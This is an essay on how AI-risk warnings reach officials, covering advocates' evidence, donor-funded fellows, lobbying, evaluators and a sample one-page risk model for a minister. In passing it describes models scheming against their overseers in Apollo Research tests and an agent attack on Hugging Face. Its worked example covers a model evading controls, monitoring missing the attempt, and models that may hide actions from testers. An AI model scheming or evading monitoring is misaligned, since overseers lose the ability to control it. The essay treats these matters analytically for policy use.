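A public signature is better evidence that an official agrees with an advocate than a warm conversation, because signing is riskier for the official. Suppose an advocate briefs 100 officials, of whom 20 agree with her. All 20 say encouraging things, and so do half of the other 80, out of courtesy. She leaves 60 meetings encouraged, but only 20 of those officials agree with her. Now suppose she asks for a public signature, and half of those who agree will give it, compared with one in twenty of the rest. She gets 14 signatures, ten of them from officials who agree with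 her. García Martínez looks for similar signs, such as an offer to introduce her to a colleague or to sponsor an event.

A claim to have the White House's support becomes less reliable as it passes from person to person. Someone who makes this claim sounds well connected, which may help her raise money or keep up her colleagues' morale. If she says the White House is hostile, she may lose the access that made people listen to her. She has probably spoken mostly to staff who were willing to see her, and the official may have agreed only that the subject was important.

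People inside government make the same mistake, as White House staff did with David Sacks before the cancelled signing in May 2026. Anyone who hears that an official agrees should ask exactly what she said and whether she has since done anything she would not otherwise have done.

### Fellows, donors and lobbyists

A fellow is a specialist who works in a politician's office or an agency for a limited time, usually while another organisation pays them. Fellows can answer a question the same afternoon and are present when colleagues draft a bill. They rank near the bottom in most congressional offices, but Orpheus noted that a member who trusts a fellow as the expert on a subject may give that fellow a lot of influence.

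In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, placed the fellows. Bordelon found one in the office of each of the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for AI.

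Critics thought the fellows would direct attention towards catastrophe and away from present harms such as bias. They also thought the resulting rules might suit the leading AI companies, with which the donors had ties. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a "conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

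Both sides may be right. A programme can choose fellows purely on merit and still change what Congress worries about, because the donor decides which subjects get fellows. If a foundation paid for a dozen specialists in AI and biological weapons and nobody paid for specialists in hiring software, senators would hear more about weapons even if every fellow were neutral. But the senators could have refused the help, and without it many offices would have had nobody who understood the technology.

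Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, called the influence covert. That seems too strong for the fellowships themselves, since Horizon had announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies and congressional offices. Secrecy matters because an official can allow for a bias she knows about, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but not for a donor she has never heard of. Fellows would be easier to trust if they disclosed the source of their pay to every colleague and stayed out of decisions that affect a former employer.

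Companies have far more people trying to influence governments than the donors do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They concede that the two figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. In the United States, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to an advocate whom García Martínez quotes, though many of them must have spent their time on matters other than AI. Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, has raised $140 million.

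These totals do not settle the argument about Horizon, because a fellow already works in the office where a lobbyist has to request a meeting. The economist Robin Hanson told POLITICO that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of the safety side. He was talking only about fellows and staff who specialise in AI policy, and he may well have been right about them.

### How a warning becomes a party's property

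The argument about donors can become partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" when it retold Bordelon's story. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a later New York Post article that described $611 million in gifts from a network of donors to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations, and said that 99.8 per cent of the candidates were Democrats. The blogger who quoted the article called it deceptive. A reader could easily conclude that nearly all of the money had gone to Democrats.

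Once officials regard a warning as the other party's cause, they lose allies by accepting it and have a reason to doubt the evidence before seeing it. The researchers also lose their access whenever the government changes. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but it was down to 49 after the 2024 election because many had lost their seats.

AI risk has not yet become a marker of party identity in this way. Two of the three senators with Horizon fellows, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, are Republicans. Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for members of both parties, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The AI Kill Switch Act also had sponsors from both parties, according to *Should AI be formally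 recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). García Martínez expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently to her briefings but found that party made little difference.

She gives every party the same message, partly because politicians compare notes. The messenger can still vary with the audience. Calvert's argument implies that a Republican president will learn more from a Republican who dislikes regulation but is still worried than from a campaigner who is always worried. But the messenger has to believe the warning, or it will become clear that he doesn't when he is first asked a hard question.

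### Evaluators, demonstrations and shared reports

Evaluators inside government have an advantage over outsiders because they can test a model themselves and give a minister a result that another specialist can check. Britain's AI Security Institute can also write directly to the Prime Minister, as it did in November 2026.

This route depends on other people's goodwill, as the institute found when it temporarily lost access to new American models that autumn. Its American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has stopped publishing results. An evaluator who works for the government can also find it awkward to report something that would embarrass it, so a minister needs outsiders as well.

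Demonstrations help people who find the subject hard to believe. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. In briefings she refers to experiments in which models schemed against the people in charge of them, and to a two-minute video of the results. Both come from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

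Such a video shows that something can happen, but not how often or what the testers did to cause it. Some of García Martínez's listeners assumed that a model must be conscious or evil to scheme, and a dramatic example could easily strengthen that mistake. The demonstrator can prevent some of these misunderstandings by saying how many times the testers tried, what instructions they gave the model and how often it misbehaved. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that people would take in "three times in 100 attempts" better than a confidence interval. Real incidents such as the Hugging Face attack may persuade more people than any staged example, because no advocate arranged them.

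The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives advisers a text that no single company or campaign group controls, though its second edition, published in February 2026, could not cover what happened that summer. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the first edition at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 and in Parliament, and García Martínez has since used the Munich speech in her briefings. Few ministers will read the report, but through such citations a researcher who gets one paragraph of it right may reach more ministers than she could meet.

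A trusted messenger is the fastest route, as Sacks's call in May 2026 showed, but offers the least assurance that the account is accurate. The White House team that considered the pandemic simulation in 2005 reduced the risk of error by taking its questions back to Robert Glass himself. Ideally, the messenger should arrange for the official to hear from the researcher and let her explain the work.

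### Putting a risk model on one page

A warning usually reaches a senior official as a page or less, whichever route it takes. The following example uses invented figures. A company plans to let a new system, Model X, run much of its research, with access to the company's internal computers. A minister's staff have asked three experts to estimate the chance that this goes badly wrong within a year, and each expert has estimated the chances of three steps leading to that outcome. The chances in the second and third rows assume that the previous step has already happened.

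| Step | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to get round its controls | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| The company's monitoring misses the attempt | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| The attempt causes major damage outside the company | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| All three happen | 0.02% | 0.4% | 6% |

The company could delay for six weeks to improve its monitoring. Suppose the delay would cost £50 million and halve the risk of major damage, which would cost £10 billion. The expected saving is then £5 billion multiplied by the probability of damage without the delay, so the delay is worthwhile if that probability is above 1 per cent. Only Expert C's estimate is that high, but if each expert is equally likely to have the right model of the danger, the probability is the average of the three estimates, about 2.1 per cent, and the delay looks worthwhile.

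Before anyone asks for a delay, government testers could spend a week planting 100 harmful actions in the company's systems and count how many the monitoring misses. That count would replace the experts' guesses in the second row.

| Part of the page | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Ministers should treat this as a top priority. | Ask the company by Friday to let government testers check its monitoring before Model X starts work next month. |
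| How the harm would happen | Model X could escape human control. | The model tries to get round its controls, the monitoring misses it, and the attempt does major damage outside the company. All three must happen. |
| How likely it is | Some experts put the risk as high as 6 per cent. | Three experts say 0.02, 0.4 and 6 per cent within a year. They differ most on whether the model will try. A six-week delay is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 per cent. |
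| What would change the advice | Hundreds of leading scientists have called for urgent action. | The testers will plant 100 harmful actions. If the monitoring misses 8 or fewer, do not ask for a delay. If it misses 22 or more, ask for one. In between, it depends how much weight you give Expert C. |

A minister who read the bad version would learn only that some people were very worried, even if everything in it were true. She could neither act on it nor tell when the worry had passed. Real advocates' notes can look similar. The *Cheat Sheet* that Torres (2026) offers to people meeting American lawmakers lists "key stats to drop", including a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, and the number of people who have signed various statements. These may well get a legislator's attention. However, the sheet is for the advocate's own use, and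 the accompanying hand-out covers incidents and a policy proposal.

The thresholds in the better version come from the table of estimates. If the monitoring misses 8 per cent of attempts, the estimate from Expert C, the most worried of the three, becomes 40 per cent of 8 per cent of 30 per cent, or just under 1 per cent, so none of the experts' estimates justifies the delay. If it misses 22 per cent, the average of all three estimates rises to just above 1 per cent.

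Such a page can still mislead. The numbers are judgements, and multiplying them compounds any errors, as it did in Lord Cherwell's paper on bombing. A capable model may also hide its actions better than the testers did, so a good test result is less reassuring than it looks. The page should include a sentence saying this and name someone the minister's staff can call.

The page should also be easy to explain accurately aloud, because an adviser will often summarise it for a minister who has not read it. The researchers can test this by asking the adviser to explain the page back to them. If she remembers the 6 per cent but forgets the other two estimates, they can correct the mistake before she briefs the minister.
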